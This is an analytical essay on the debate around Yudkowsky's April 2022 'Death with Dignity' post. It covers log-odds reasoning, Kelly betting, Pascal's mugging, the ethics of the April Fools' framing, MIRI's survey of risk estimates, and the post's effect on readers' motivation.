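One commenter objected that an agent trying to maximize log odds would contradict itself. Suppose a coin flip decides whether humanity has a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55 per cent, which is better than a flat 0.5 per cent. But the log odds of the two results are −9.96 and −6.63, and their average, −8.30, is equivalent to a flat chance of 0.32 per cent. A flat 0.5 per cent has log odds of −7.64, so an agent that averages log odds would choose it over the coin flip, even though it makes humanity more likely to die.

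The commenter objected that such an agent violates the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some numerical score attached to the outcomes. Here the only outcomes are survival and extinction. If survival scores 1 and extinction 0, the average is the probability of survival, and an agent who cares about nothing else has to prefer the coin flip.

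Inconsistent preferences can cost money. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who pays to exchange one lottery ticket for another and then, if a coin comes up heads, pays to change back. An agent that maximises expected log odds can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose it has the flat 0.5 per cent chance of survival and can switch to the coin flip, whose result it expects never to learn. It treats the coin flip as a 0.55 per cent chance and pays a dollar to switch. If someone then promises to reveal the result tonight, the agent averages the log odds of the two outcomes, gets a lower value than the log odds of 0.5 per cent, and pays another dollar to switch back.

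The agent would also avoid learning which of the two situations humanity was in. A test that revealed this would leave the overall chance of survival at 0.55 per cent but lower the agent's expected score by 0.8 bits. The agent would rather let the real chance drop to 0.4 per cent than take the test. Yudkowsky thought dignity required people to go on facing reality, so he can hardly have wanted this.

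This happens because the log-odds function is concave below 50 per cent, so spreading the probability out lowers the average score. The commenter mistakenly called the logarithm convex, but the conclusion is right for probabilities this low. Above 50 per cent the function is convex, and the agent makes the opposite mistake. It would prefer a coin flip between 99 and 99.9 per cent, which averages 99.45, to a fixed 99.5 per cent.

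None of this affects someone who works out a single overall probability for each option before converting it into log odds, because the option with the highest probability then always has the highest log odds. The commenter conceded this for policies chosen at one particular moment. Vaniver, another LessWrong user, pointed out that people need not maximize the unit they measure in, just as they count their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. The post calls log odds the "measuring units" of dignity, so this is a fair reading.

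On that reading, the goal is the same as "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome. A reader asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky had used logarithms. Someone answered that his version adds beliefs about the situation: the default chance is very low, most plans that seem to offer a decent chance are fake, and many smaller steps could help a real plan if one turned up. For example, electing a president who thinks clearly about AI would not solve alignment, but it would make a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb more likely to work.

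### Betting a fraction of the bankroll

Yudkowsky defended trying to improve the log odds in the short run by comparing it to gambling. People bet only a fraction of their bankroll, he wrote, when they expect more chances to bet and when extra money eventually becomes less valuable to them. Such a person would turn down a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all. He thought the same reasoning applied to survival, provided that people expect more chances to improve the log odds but no chance to gain a large amount of probability at once.

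The right stake for his example is easy to work out. If a gambler bets a fraction f at even money, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a 51 per cent chance of winning, the logarithm of the bankroll grows on average by

0.51 log(1 + f) + 0.49 log(1 − f)

per bet. This is greatest where 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The gambler should stake 2 per cent each time, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

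A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should instead stake everything on every bet, as the LessWrong user kaarelh showed in a short proof. Whatever has happened before, staking everything on the last bet multiplies the expected bankroll by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, which is more than any smaller stake achieves. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier bet in turn. After ten bets the expected bankroll has grown by 22 per cent, but the gambler has a 99.88 per cent chance of being bankrupt. The expected gain comes entirely from the other 0.12 per cent of cases, in which the gambler has 1,024 times the original sum.

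Having many bets to come is therefore not enough to justify small stakes. The gambler also needs a reason to value the last dollar less than the first, which is why Yudkowsky included that condition. The probability of survival does have a ceiling, at 100 per cent.

Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival without further help, and someone proposes a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the odds and a 49 per cent chance of reducing them to zero. If no other opportunity is coming, the gamble is barely worth taking, because it raises the chance of survival to 0.102 per cent. If ten safe doublings of the odds will follow, it is a terrible idea. Those doublings alone would raise the chance to 50.6 per cent, whereas taking the gamble first would give humanity a 51 per cent chance of reaching 67.2 per cent, or about 34 per cent overall.

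In this example, refusing is better if at least five safe doublings remain. Yudkowsky expected only a few bits in total, perhaps from a lower starting point, so his forecast does not clearly meet the conditions he set. But the gamble never improves a tiny chance by more than a fiftieth, and it could do humanity great harm if the forecast is too gloomy, so a pessimist who might be wrong has good reason to refuse it.

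The commenter who had raised the objection was not fully satisfied and cited conservation of expected evidence. A rational person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, because otherwise they already know which way to revise it. Someone certain that ten doublings are coming should put the chance of survival at 50.6 per cent now. In the post, Yudkowsky had applied the same principle to bad news, writing that good Bayesians already know more is on the way.

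This rules out keeping score by watching one's estimate rise and expecting it to keep rising. But one can still compare humanity's chance of survival with a project to its chance without it, and Yudkowsky defined dignity relative to what would otherwise have happened. The 0.1 per cent in the example is such a baseline, whereas a forecast would have to include the later doublings.

The commenter did accept log odds as a rule of thumb, and compared it to WalkSAT, a program for problems with many constraints. It changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, although only a solution that breaks none is useful. Yudkowsky replied that the important distinction was between long-term and short-term play. In the long term, he wrote, people should play for absolute probability, but in the short term they can chase dignity, as long as the feeling of reward leads them to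 the same actions. Another reader found this helpful enough to want it in the post.

Short-term and long-term play can also favour different projects. An anonymous commenter noted that anyone who cares about absolute probability should pay special attention to the possibility that things are less bad than they look, because the same effort raises the probability more near the middle of the curve. Suppose a pessimist is 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent possibility that it is really 30 per cent. One project would add one bit of log odds only if the gloomy view is right, and another would do so only if the hopeful view is right. Averaged over the two views, the first project adds 0.9 bits and the second adds 0.1. But the first raises the overall chance of survival from 3.09 to 3.18 per cent, while the second raises it to 4.7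 per cent.

The second project is clearly better, but a pessimist who counts dignity points in the obvious way will choose the first. This is a more serious problem than the coin flip, because alignment researchers actually have to choose which view of alignment to work on. Choosing the second project doesn't require the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky attacked in Q2. The pessimist still gives the hopeful view only a 10 per cent chance, and works on it because work there would do the most good.

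### Whether tiny odds justify the effort

Log odds cannot show whether a project is worth a person's time. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of survival raises the log odds by one bit but the probability by only one millionth. One commenter thought it would be more dignified to get some other value out of the remaining years than to keep working on something one truly believed was futile.

Bensinger answered that a few years of anyone's experience were worth far too little, compared with the whole long-term future, to justify giving up. He argued that giving up might make sense if the future were 10 or even 1,000 times as valuable as those years, but that the real difference was too large for people to grasp emotionally. He called giving up too early on these grounds an arithmetic error.

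A user named jbash denied that it was an error, and placed a much lower value on a vast, expanding civilization. Another commenter, Jalex S, tested this by asking jbash to choose between an imaginary billion dollars and raising the chance of civilization lasting another thousand years from one in 10 million to one in a million. That increase is 3.3 bits, the same as one digit of the lock. Jbash turned down the money, partly because the only interesting way to spend it would be on influencing the future of civilization. But jbash did not work on alignment and had no idea how to make a large contribution to it.

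Vanessa Kosoy, who put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, objected to Bensinger's utilitarian reasoning. Kosoy thought utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce, was very far from what people actually value. Kosoy would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and might have quit alignment research if the odds were as low as Yudkowsky seemed to think.

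Bensinger said that he would accept a year of torture to create ten planets of thriving civilizations, or would at least take a pill that gave him the resolve to do it. Kosoy doubted that he would take the pill, because people often talk about "resolve" to explain away the gap between what they say they want and what they choose. Kosoy would save a son or daughter over an intergalactic network of civilizations that could never return the favor. A user called lexande would make the sacrifice to save ten existing planets but not to create ten new ones.

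*On expected utility, part 2* offers an argument for Bensinger's side. Suppose you are indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and flipping a coin to save either twice as many or nobody. If you start with one certain life and make this exchange seven times, you end up with a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128 people. After twenty exchanges, you have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If every exchange is acceptable, it is hard to object to the result.

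Kosoy can reject one of the steps without being inconsistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which Kosoy endorsed, does not require that twice as many lives always be worth twice as much. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, say a million times the value of your own life, then it is never worth giving up your life for a chance smaller than one in a million, whatever the outcome. If there is no limit, some prize is always big enough to outweigh a certain good, however unlikely the prize is, which philosophers call fanaticism. More careful multiplication will not settle the disagreement between Bensinger and Kosoy, because they disagree about how value grows with the number of lives.

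Lexande also compared the case for working on alignment at tiny odds to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You hardly believe the threat, but the number is so large that, by a simple expected value calculation, you should pay. Defenders of work on AI risk had long rejected the comparison by arguing that the danger was not improbable. Lexande argued that the comparison is fair if the danger is likely but the chance of averting it is minute.

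Bensinger distinguished AI risk from the original puzzle, in which a stranger can invent a larger number of victims with very little effort, so the claimed stakes grow much faster than the claim loses credibility. Nobody has to invent the number of people an AI catastrophe would kill. He agreed that at some point the odds become too small to bother with, but thought humanity was nowhere near it, because one in 20 or one in 1,000 is far greater than one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). He said that raising the chance from one in a googolplex to five in a googolplex would obviously not be worth hard work. That increase would earn 2.3 bits of dignity, so by his own account a good score is not a sufficient reason to make the effort.

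Lexande suggested ignoring any chance so small that an event that unlikely wouldn't be expected even once in human history. For alignment, lexande put the cutoff at about one in 1,000, and withdrew the objection for anyone who thought the chance of success was above 1 per cent. Lexande also thought that much depends on whether people who will never be born count as a loss. If they don't, spending $10 billion to reduce the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in 10,000 saves a million lives on average, at $10,000 each. Lexande thought the money would be better spent on the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets.

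Another user asked whether voting was a Pascal's mugging too, since one vote almost never decides an election. Lexande thought it usually was not, because voters act with many like-minded people, and the group has a fair chance of changing the result. An alignment researcher can reason the same way if somebody in the field will probably succeed, but not if the whole field has almost no chance. The argument works well for Kosoy, whose estimate is 30 per cent, but a reader who accepts Yudkowsky's figure of nearly zero has to value the distant future about as highly as Bensinger does.

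## How much of it was a joke

Some readers debated whether a near-zero chance was worth fighting for, assuming that Yudkowsky really thought the chance was that low. Others weren't sure he did. He had posted the essay on April Fools' Day under a title that sounds like a parody of a press release, and in its last exchange, Q6, he appeared to take everything back. Within about a week, Rob Bensinger explained on the thread, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and Q6 were jokes and the rest was serious.

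### The way out in Q6

In Q5, the imaginary reader asks whether it is wise to speak plainly when fools may be driven to desperation. Yudkowsky answers that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and that it hadn't particularly worked. He adds that one should still offer those who might panic "an easy line of retreat", which leads directly into Q6.

The reader notices the date and asks if the whole post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then corrects himself and calls it "a preview of what might be needful to say later", if matters ever become that desperate. The reader is relieved, but Yudkowsky replies that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, and should do so by working out what is true and considering nothing else.

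The reader would prefer to be told, and Yudkowsky replies that many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning, think it wrong to believe one person without weighing other opinions. He adds that lots of very serious people will say that AGI is thirty years away and that nobody has solidly refuted the existing plans for alignment. He expects people who find this persuasive to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they keep believing it. When the reader offers to give his gloomy view some small probability, he says he would rather they didn't, unless it only makes them stay out of the gloomy people's way.

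Readers who want comfort can stop at "Why, of course!", but those who keep asking are told to look at the evidence. Yudkowsky let readers take that comfort without much respect for their reasons, having attacked the same kind of comfort in Q2 as an escape from unpleasant thoughts.

### Signs that he meant it

People who knew Yudkowsky's earlier writing had little trouble telling how much of the post was a joke. He had talked about dying with dignity in much the same terms, without joking, in the dialogues of late 2021. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish reported having heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year. Ladish thought that "MIRI announces" might be a joke but was pretty sure that most of the content was serious.

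Another commenter had read a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his arguments for expecting doom, and valued it enough that they would have given several months of their life to see it. Yudkowsky was therefore already circulating a serious version of the argument when he posted the essay. He published the list that June, without a disclaimer.

Readers without this background had more trouble telling how serious the post was. One asked, "completely seriously", how people on LessWrong could help now that MIRI had changed its strategy, and a reply called for a market in dignity certificates. Another couldn't tell whether MIRI stood behind the post, and suspected that its "Why, of course!" was sarcastic. The user lc told them to take the post as real, because Yudkowsky wouldn't otherwise have posted it, and described the April Fools' element as "diplomatic cover". A sympathetic commenter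 who suspected Yudkowsky was overconfident added that the overconfidence might belong to "his April first identity".

AprilSR, another user, guessed that the line about a preview was roughly true, though less reassuring than it sounded. On this reading, MIRI had become more pessimistic, but the post was "a tad extra bleak". The interpretation was sensible given the wording, but wrong according to Bensinger's later account.

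### Whether the joke was a lie

One commenter said they would count Q6 as a lie if Yudkowsky did believe things were this desperate, unless he clarified. They had Q4 in mind, where he rejects lying to keep people calm because it makes good people's words uninformative and leaves them unable to coordinate. The commenter had grounds for suspicion, since Soares had written that he knew of no plan for a very good future that had much hope of success, and Yudkowsky had sounded just as gloomy in the September 2021 chat.

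Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive. He thought people shouldn't use the same word for saying he is a teapot, when everyone knows he isn't, as for misrepresenting whether he has a sexually transmitted disease. He added that some things can be put across only by saying what is literally untrue, and that 1 April suits this better than most days for someone who doesn't want to be a liar.

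The commenter asked what exactly everyone was supposed to know, since it seemed unclear whether Yudkowsky thought survival so unlikely that people should aim to die with dignity. The commenter then described how such a joke can become a lie. Someone says one thing on April Fools' Day, then claims to step outside the joke and announces that it was false and that something else is true. If the speaker doesn't believe the second statement either, and some listeners plausibly might, it is a lie even on April Fools' Day.

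This objection seems right about the line in which Yudkowsky calls the post a preview. His "Why, of course!" could pass as a remark too absurd to be taken literally, since he qualifies it immediately. But writers do sometimes try out a message before they need it, so calling the post a preview isn't absurd, and at least one attentive reader more or less believed it.

A reader who did not feel deceived offered a different defense. They argued that Yudkowsky had openly made it impossible to tell whether he believed what he was saying, which was honest enough if he wanted to say something without revealing whether he believed it. When asked whether more than 90 per cent of readers would have realized that the disclaimer was untrue, the reader replied, "It's not clear to me," and added, "Maybe it is an April fool joke!" This defense may clear Yudkowsky of lying, but it is inconsistent with his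 claim that everyone knew the disclaimer was untrue.

Alex Vermillion, another commenter, found the teapot argument strange coming from Yudkowsky, who had once spent an impressive amount of time looking for a way to never fully lie. Vermillion wrote that Yudkowsky could have titled the essay "Flagh guc Pontre" and handed out a codebook, but that using words in a private sense felt like giving up on truth in communication altogether.

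Vaniver proposed "collusion" as a word for something between honesty and lying. A guest who praises a bad dinner, for example, is helping a cook who would rather believe it was good than know the truth. Collusion gives the other person what they want, whereas a lie mostly serves the teller at the other person's expense. On this account, Yudkowsky wanted to give an excuse to people who needed to dismiss him for their mental health. The best he could offer was to announce his main change of strategy on 1 April and confirm in the post itself that it was a joke. Vaniver agreed that it was bad form to follow a true statement with "April Fools" and a false one.

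Collusion describes the cook's case because the guest knows whom he is talking to, but Yudkowsky was writing for everyone at once. The same sentence that reassured a frightened reader also misinformed a newcomer who wanted to know what MIRI thought and had not agreed to any pretense.

### Bensinger's clarification

One reader said that, from the outside, they saw a MIRI authority figure stating that death with dignity was the policy, and asked whether that was true. Bensinger answered at length and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed his comment.

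He wrote that the post honestly described how Yudkowsky saw the situation and an attitude Yudkowsky had found fairly motivating. It also sincerely suggested that others who shared this pessimism might adopt the same attitude to avoid fooling themselves. He called the answer to Q6 a joke because it half pretended that everything before it was a joke. The title was a joke partly because it sounded comical and partly because it made little sense, since neither a high p(doom) nor a mental framing is a strategy. He said the post was not a preview of something MIRI might need to say later.

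He then listed possible meanings of "MIRI's new strategy is 'Death with Dignity'" and marked each one true or false.

| Possible meaning | Verdict | Bensinger's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thinks humanity's chances are very low and will go on acting accordingly | True | This differs little from much of MIRI's past, and researchers choose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares |
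| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success extremely low, say below 5 per cent | False | The answers to his 2021 survey varied too much |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity | False | MIRI dictates neither their estimates nor how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | False, "obviously" | None given |
| MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved | False, "obviously" | None given |

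Because the first statement is weighted, and Yudkowsky and Soares had more say over MIRI's decisions than anyone else, it could be true even if most of the staff were more hopeful than they were. Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board and loved the post, made a similar point about the post's title. She thought a more accurate version, in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, would be that Eliezer announces on MIRI's behalf that MIRI has adopted the strategy.

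The fourth statement is less simple than "obviously" suggests. Vaniver thought MIRI's staff would in some sense have given up if they kept coming to work but aimed to die with more dignity instead of winning the future. Bensinger disagreed, because he saw himself as working to win. He had never been optimistic, so a little extra gloom wouldn't change that.

But in a later comment, he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were discouraged. They felt their past alignment research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on or to make MIRI's focus. People who said MIRI had given up were wrong about its purpose but nearly right about its two leaders' own technical work.

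Bensinger didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did, but he offered three guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". They were also less sure which concrete actions would best reduce the danger. So they had come to think that survival was more likely if the wider community had much more candid conversations and produced more people who thought exceptionally clearly about the problem. In his later comment, Bensinger added that because the two men were no longer concentrating on research, they had fewer valuable alternatives to explaining their views.

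The 1 April date was a poor choice if the post was meant to be candid. One commenter took so long to work out whether it expressed Yudkowsky's real thoughts or thoughts he might have in some possible future that they hesitated to call it candid without qualification.

### What five answers can show

As evidence that MIRI's researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's outlook, Bensinger cited a survey he had run eleven months earlier. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centers, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 replies between 3 and 26 May 2021 (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

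He first asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. For comparison, he asked respondents to imagine a huge effort, such as ten thousand of the best researchers working together for 200 years before anyone built AGI. He then asked how likely the same loss of value was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The five MIRI figures, 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent, are answers to the second question.

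These figures are not quite estimates of extinction, because a future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity misses most of what it might have achieved could also count as a drastic loss. One respondent complained that the phrase covered both a great future that could have been greater and the destruction of the world, and gave 20 per cent as a compromise between them. Another, who answered 96 per cent and so was probably one of the five, expected some developers not to care what their AI did. This person counted the resulting deaths as unintended anyway, and said the figure would otherwise be about 85 per cent.

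The five answers average 80 per cent, with a median of 70. The whole sample had a mean of about 40 and a median of 30, so even the lowest of the five answers was more than twice the overall median. Bensinger had overestimated how worried the field was. He had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk above 10 per cent on a question like the first. Of the 19 respondents who fit his description, 11 (58 per cent) did.

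In April 2022 Bensinger used the five replies to refute the claim that everyone at MIRI put the chance of success below 5 per cent. Five were enough for this, because a single exception would refute the claim and there were three. The refutation holds only if nobody had changed their mind much since replying, and Bensinger thought the range of views had not changed much.

The replies are very weak evidence of how common extreme pessimism was at MIRI. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people there, and two of the five who identified themselves as MIRI staff gave answers above 95 per cent. The share among all 17 could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the other 12 would have answered that way, to 82 per cent, if all of them would have. Some of the 12 may have replied without naming an employer, as 17 of the 44 respondents did. Bensinger acknowledged that either MIRI's optimists or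 its pessimists might have been less likely to answer.

### What "0%" meant

Bensinger wrote in his clarification that some phrases in the post, such as "0% probability", were not strictly literal, and put this down to Yudkowsky's colloquial style. Elsewhere in the thread he argued that the figure was obviously not zero, since the post is explicitly about how to succeed.

Raemon, who had wondered how many zeros Yudkowsky had in mind, thought "obviously" was too strong. He saw no reason not to take Yudkowsky at his word, and if Yudkowsky meant something else, Raemon wanted him to say so in the post. Someone replied that talk of gaining dignity already implied a chance above zero, but small enough to round down to zero.

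That settles the literal question, but not how small the chance is. If Yudkowsky was rounding to the nearest whole percentage point, "0%" covers anything below 0.5 per cent, and a chance can double "from 0% to 0%" if it starts below 0.25 per cent. Another commenter assumed about three significant digits. If that means three decimal places of probability, the chance is below 0.05 per cent, and it has to start below 0.025 per cent to double and still round to zero. Raemon also wanted to know how firmly Yudkowsky held the figure. A confident estimate of one in a million would require far more knowledge of how AI will turn out than a rough guess of "Probably 0%, but maybe 1%".

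Other readers did take the number at face value. One wrote that Yudkowsky gave alignment a 0 per cent chance of succeeding, but that a serious attempt at policy had a better than 50 per cent chance, and concluded that people should work on stopping AGI by law. A newcomer who recognized Yudkowsky's name from the essays on rationality asked why everyone on the site agreed that there was no hope. Bensinger replied that this overstated the post. He read Yudkowsky as arguing that success looked hard enough that people should accept they would probably fail, not that it was impossible or too unlikely to try for.

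The newcomer's mistake is understandable, because Yudkowsky wrote in the first lines that survival was "unattainable", and the definition that rules out a chance of exactly zero comes much later. He never gave a number in the thread.

### Cover for extreme claims

Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter who strongly downvoted the post, thought the confusion might be useful to Yudkowsky, because publishing on April Fools' Day gave him plausible deniability about how seriously he meant claims that Gaensbauer considered extreme and poorly supported. Gaensbauer didn't think the whole post was a joke, since Yudkowsky had been voicing some of these opinions for months. He complained that nobody could tell which parts were exaggerated, and that Q6 did nothing to clarify this.

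He also objected that a post announcing a new strategy contained almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently. MIRI depended on communities that needed to know what it was really doing. Four people connected with MIRI had commented without resolving this, so he called on Soares and Malo Bourgon, another of its leaders, to explain independently of Yudkowsky how Yudkowsky's recent writing related to official policy.

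Bensinger pointed Gaensbauer to the clarification. Gaensbauer said it helped significantly, but that if even MIRI's communications lead could only offer a best guess about which parts were jokes, it was no surprise that other people were confused. He thought MIRI could have avoided a lot of trouble by publishing some of the same points months earlier. Bensinger believed it had done so more than once, though he agreed that a post collecting them was overdue. He also worried that Gaensbauer was asking for stricter standards for pessimistic claims than for hopeful ones. Gaensbauer denied this and said he had wanted the reasoning and an explanation of what had changed.

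By the end he no longer suspected that MIRI had lost its way, only that its plans were still changing. He also conceded that many of the people alarmed by Yudkowsky's statements had probably not read the full post.

The charge of deniability doesn't explain Yudkowsky's motives well. He had made the claim under his own name five months earlier, circulated a longer defense of it in private, and then approved a public statement that he meant it, which a writer who wants to be able to disown a claim does not usually do. For those few days, though, the effect was much as Gaensbauer described, because the forecast could be called a joke when someone challenged it and serious when someone dismissed it as a joke.

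Bensinger came to agree with part of the criticism. One commenter had accused Yudkowsky of blurring sarcasm and sincerity in front of readers who treated him as an authority, and knew three people who had lost most of a day to the post. Bensinger replied that the title was a mistake because it led people to expect a prank, when the post was basically serious. A small joke at the end bothered him less, but he thought the line about a preview was also a mistake because it "sounds too plausible". In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agreed that the post should not have been framed as an April Fools' joke. He assumed that Yudkowsky had not expected such an impact, because Yudkowsky had already said much the same thing in a widely read post the previous November.

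He had complained about the title before the post went up, but had also told Yudkowsky that he would rather see it published with a bad title than not at all.

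## Whether the post demoralized its readers

Yudkowsky offered dignity as a way to keep people working when the odds looked hopeless. Some readers started working on alignment after reading the post, and a few found it calming. Others cried, lost a day to it or decided to do something else with their lives. Almost all the evidence comes from what people wrote on LessWrong about themselves and their friends, much of it within days of the post. It is much better evidence of which effects occurred than of how common they were.

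### AI_WAIFU's refusal

The first comment LessWrong displays under the post, by a user called AI_WAIFU, opens with due respect and then "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that someone with that goal would not fight nearly as hard. If humanity did survive, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back and see that they had settled for dying with dignity. They wanted "a catgirl volcano lair", and expected their brain to spend energy only on a plan that might lead to one.

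AI_WAIFU also thought the post contradicted everything that two heroes of the community's fiction stood for. One was the Harry of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, the community's founder. This Harry refuses to accept that anyone has to die. The other was the Comet King, a similar figure from a novel by the blogger Scott Alexander. Said Achmiz, another user, replied that Harry and the Comet King don't exist, so their attitude has no bearing on what real people should do. Someone answered that both authors had designed their heroes as models of how a rational person ought to behave, which makes the stories a kind of argument. That is fair, although an author can also make a hero's defiance succeed.

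Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, and expected the result to do more good without being less accurate. The commenter said that, among people with accurate beliefs, those with positive attitudes do better than those with negative ones, but gave no evidence.

Bensinger loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought each guarded against a different mistake: refusing to think about dying, which may make people lose sight of reality, and aiming to die well, which may make them lose motivation. A user called RHollerith wanted to give more weight to Yudkowsky's advice because he had spent about 15 years trying to help people become effective at this work. Bensinger agreed that this experience counted for something, but he read AI_WAIFU as making a claim about psychology, which someone can get right without knowing much about AI. He would not recommend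 the dignity framing to everyone doing good work.

One reader wrote that some people can believe there is next to no chance "and yet go out swinging", and planned to be one of them. The user lc replied, "In my experience, most people cannot."

### Readers who took it badly

When somebody asked how to help with MIRI's new strategy, one commenter suggested guidance for people struggling with the idea that humanity is doomed, and mentioned in passing that the post "literally brought me to tears". The commenter argued that such guidance would also help the research, because unhappy researchers burn out. They guessed that the idea hurts between 10 and 40 per cent of AI researchers pretty badly, but admitted to not knowing much about researchers' states of mind.

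A climate activist called Portia replied that despair had been paralyzing members of Portia's movement, some of whom were suicidal, and that the movement had come to treat this as a primary threat to its work. It ran trainings and events, and asked members which useful activities they could keep up for another decade. Portia said this was working, and that optimism had turned out to be neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that makes people act. If that is right, Yudkowsky could be correct that people can work without expecting to win, and still have chosen a bad way to help them do it.

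One commenter said that three people they knew had lost most of a day trying to stop thinking about the post, and blamed its confusing tone. A user called Kenny was troubled by the content instead, replying that the post had seemed clear and obvious but would probably ruin Kenny's day anyway.

Someone in the thread had reminded others that they could face reality without making themselves miserable. One reader answered that "the anime protagonist just told everyone that there's no hope", and that a person of their temperament could not do both. The comment ended, "I'm going to go drinking." Someone conceded in reply that feeling terrible while staying in touch with reality might then be the best option available, but referred the reader to the post's Q1 about the idea of drinking until the end of the world.

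A user called Mawrak found the post "severely demotivating" and wondered about giving up work for pleasure. In a longer comment, Mawrak described having serious doubts about what to believe, then rejecting the forecast on the grounds that nobody can accurately predict events more than three years ahead, including the end of humanity. When another user took this as advice to do nothing for now, Mawrak denied it and said that important work was already under way. Mawrak's argument counts equally against confident optimism, which weakens the objection a skeptic could make that it is just the kind of escape from unpleasant thoughts Yudkowsky warned about.

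The word "dignity" itself bothered some people. One reader told Bensinger on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was upsetting to come across. Bensinger apologized and said he did not know whether such reports would persuade Yudkowsky and Soares that the term did more harm than good. He suggested that if the phrase motivated one group and demoralized another, someone could write instructions for making a web browser replace it with something sillier.

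Most of these people were readers whose connection to the field is unclear. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, however, Ladish described a conversation the day before with a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was pretty sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. The report is second-hand, and Yudkowsky had been repeating that message for months, so the April post can be only partly responsible.

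Yudkowsky's pessimism may also have discouraged people from speaking. In June 2022 he published his longer list of reasons to expect doom, and a reader in the discussion that followed said that LessWrong had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity". The reader said that thinking about Yudkowsky's worldview had harmed their mental health, and that they would never post their questions and criticisms on the site. Another user argued that the lesson most people took from Yudkowsky was that they should keep quiet because they were not him and could not think properly about the subject.

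A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment had written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky but kept it private. When Yudkowsky asked why, the student's reasons included the effort of turning the list into a proper post, worry about looking like a self-impressed newcomer, and an expectation that somebody better known would write a better reply, as Christiano then did. Fear was only part of the explanation, and little of that fear was specific to the April post. Yudkowsky's bluntness even encouraged one commenter, who said they would take their own plan to him first because he obviously wasn't trying to look professional.

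People kept looking for help with these feelings. A guide to confronting doom appeared on LessWrong on 13 April 2022, a compilation of mental-health resources for people worried about alignment followed in May 2023, and a collection and review of various approaches followed in April 2025. All three link to Ladish's essay. But AI improved a great deal over those years, which gave people reasons to be frightened that were unrelated to Yudkowsky.

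### The students at MIT

The most detailed report of people changing their plans came from the MIT student who wrote that the post had put two of three friends off working on AI. All three were final-year computer science students about to begin master's degrees. Until that day, the student had been leaning toward AI over a well-paid career in distributed systems or cryptography, which would have provided money to give away.

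The friends had concluded that if Yudkowsky was wrong, the field must be somewhat ridiculous. Christiano replied that this followed only if Yudkowsky spoke for the whole field, and that a plurality of people with real experience of AI disagreed with Yudkowsky's basic outlook. Christiano thought that if the student had cared about alignment mainly out of deference to Yudkowsky, it made sense to stop deferring. Bensinger agreed, warned the student against rushing to a settled conclusion, and recommended an older essay about people who give up in advance on problems that are only moderately hard.

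A user called Not Relevant was sorry to lose the students, because several lines of research needed capable people. Not Relevant also thought that Yudkowsky's way of counting progress was a poor way to recruit people. The prospect of raising humanity's chances from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would not persuade most newcomers to make large professional and emotional sacrifices during the ten years they might have left. Someone who does not already put enormous weight on the distant future needs to hear that the chance may be much higher than 0.1 per cent. This objection holds even if Yudkowsky's number is right.

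The field may not have lost as much as the first comment suggested. The student later explained that a childhood wish to help people live longer had led them to AI, which they had wanted to use to cure aging. They had thought about its dangers mainly because people like Yudkowsky mentioned them. They were also considering a cryptocurrency startup, and by the end of the exchange were asking how soon machine learning would become the more profitable business.

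Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the student should go into AI without a plan for making it safer. He thought it might even be worth paying people with some interest in AGI to stay out of the industry. By his reasoning, a post that demoralized two talented programmers could do some good if it kept them away from AI companies.

### Readers who decided to help

One reader asked why so many people had upvoted the post. It seemed to them unlikely to make anyone happier or more productive, and its popularity made them feel they were going crazy. Most of the reports that the post did some good are in the answers to this question.

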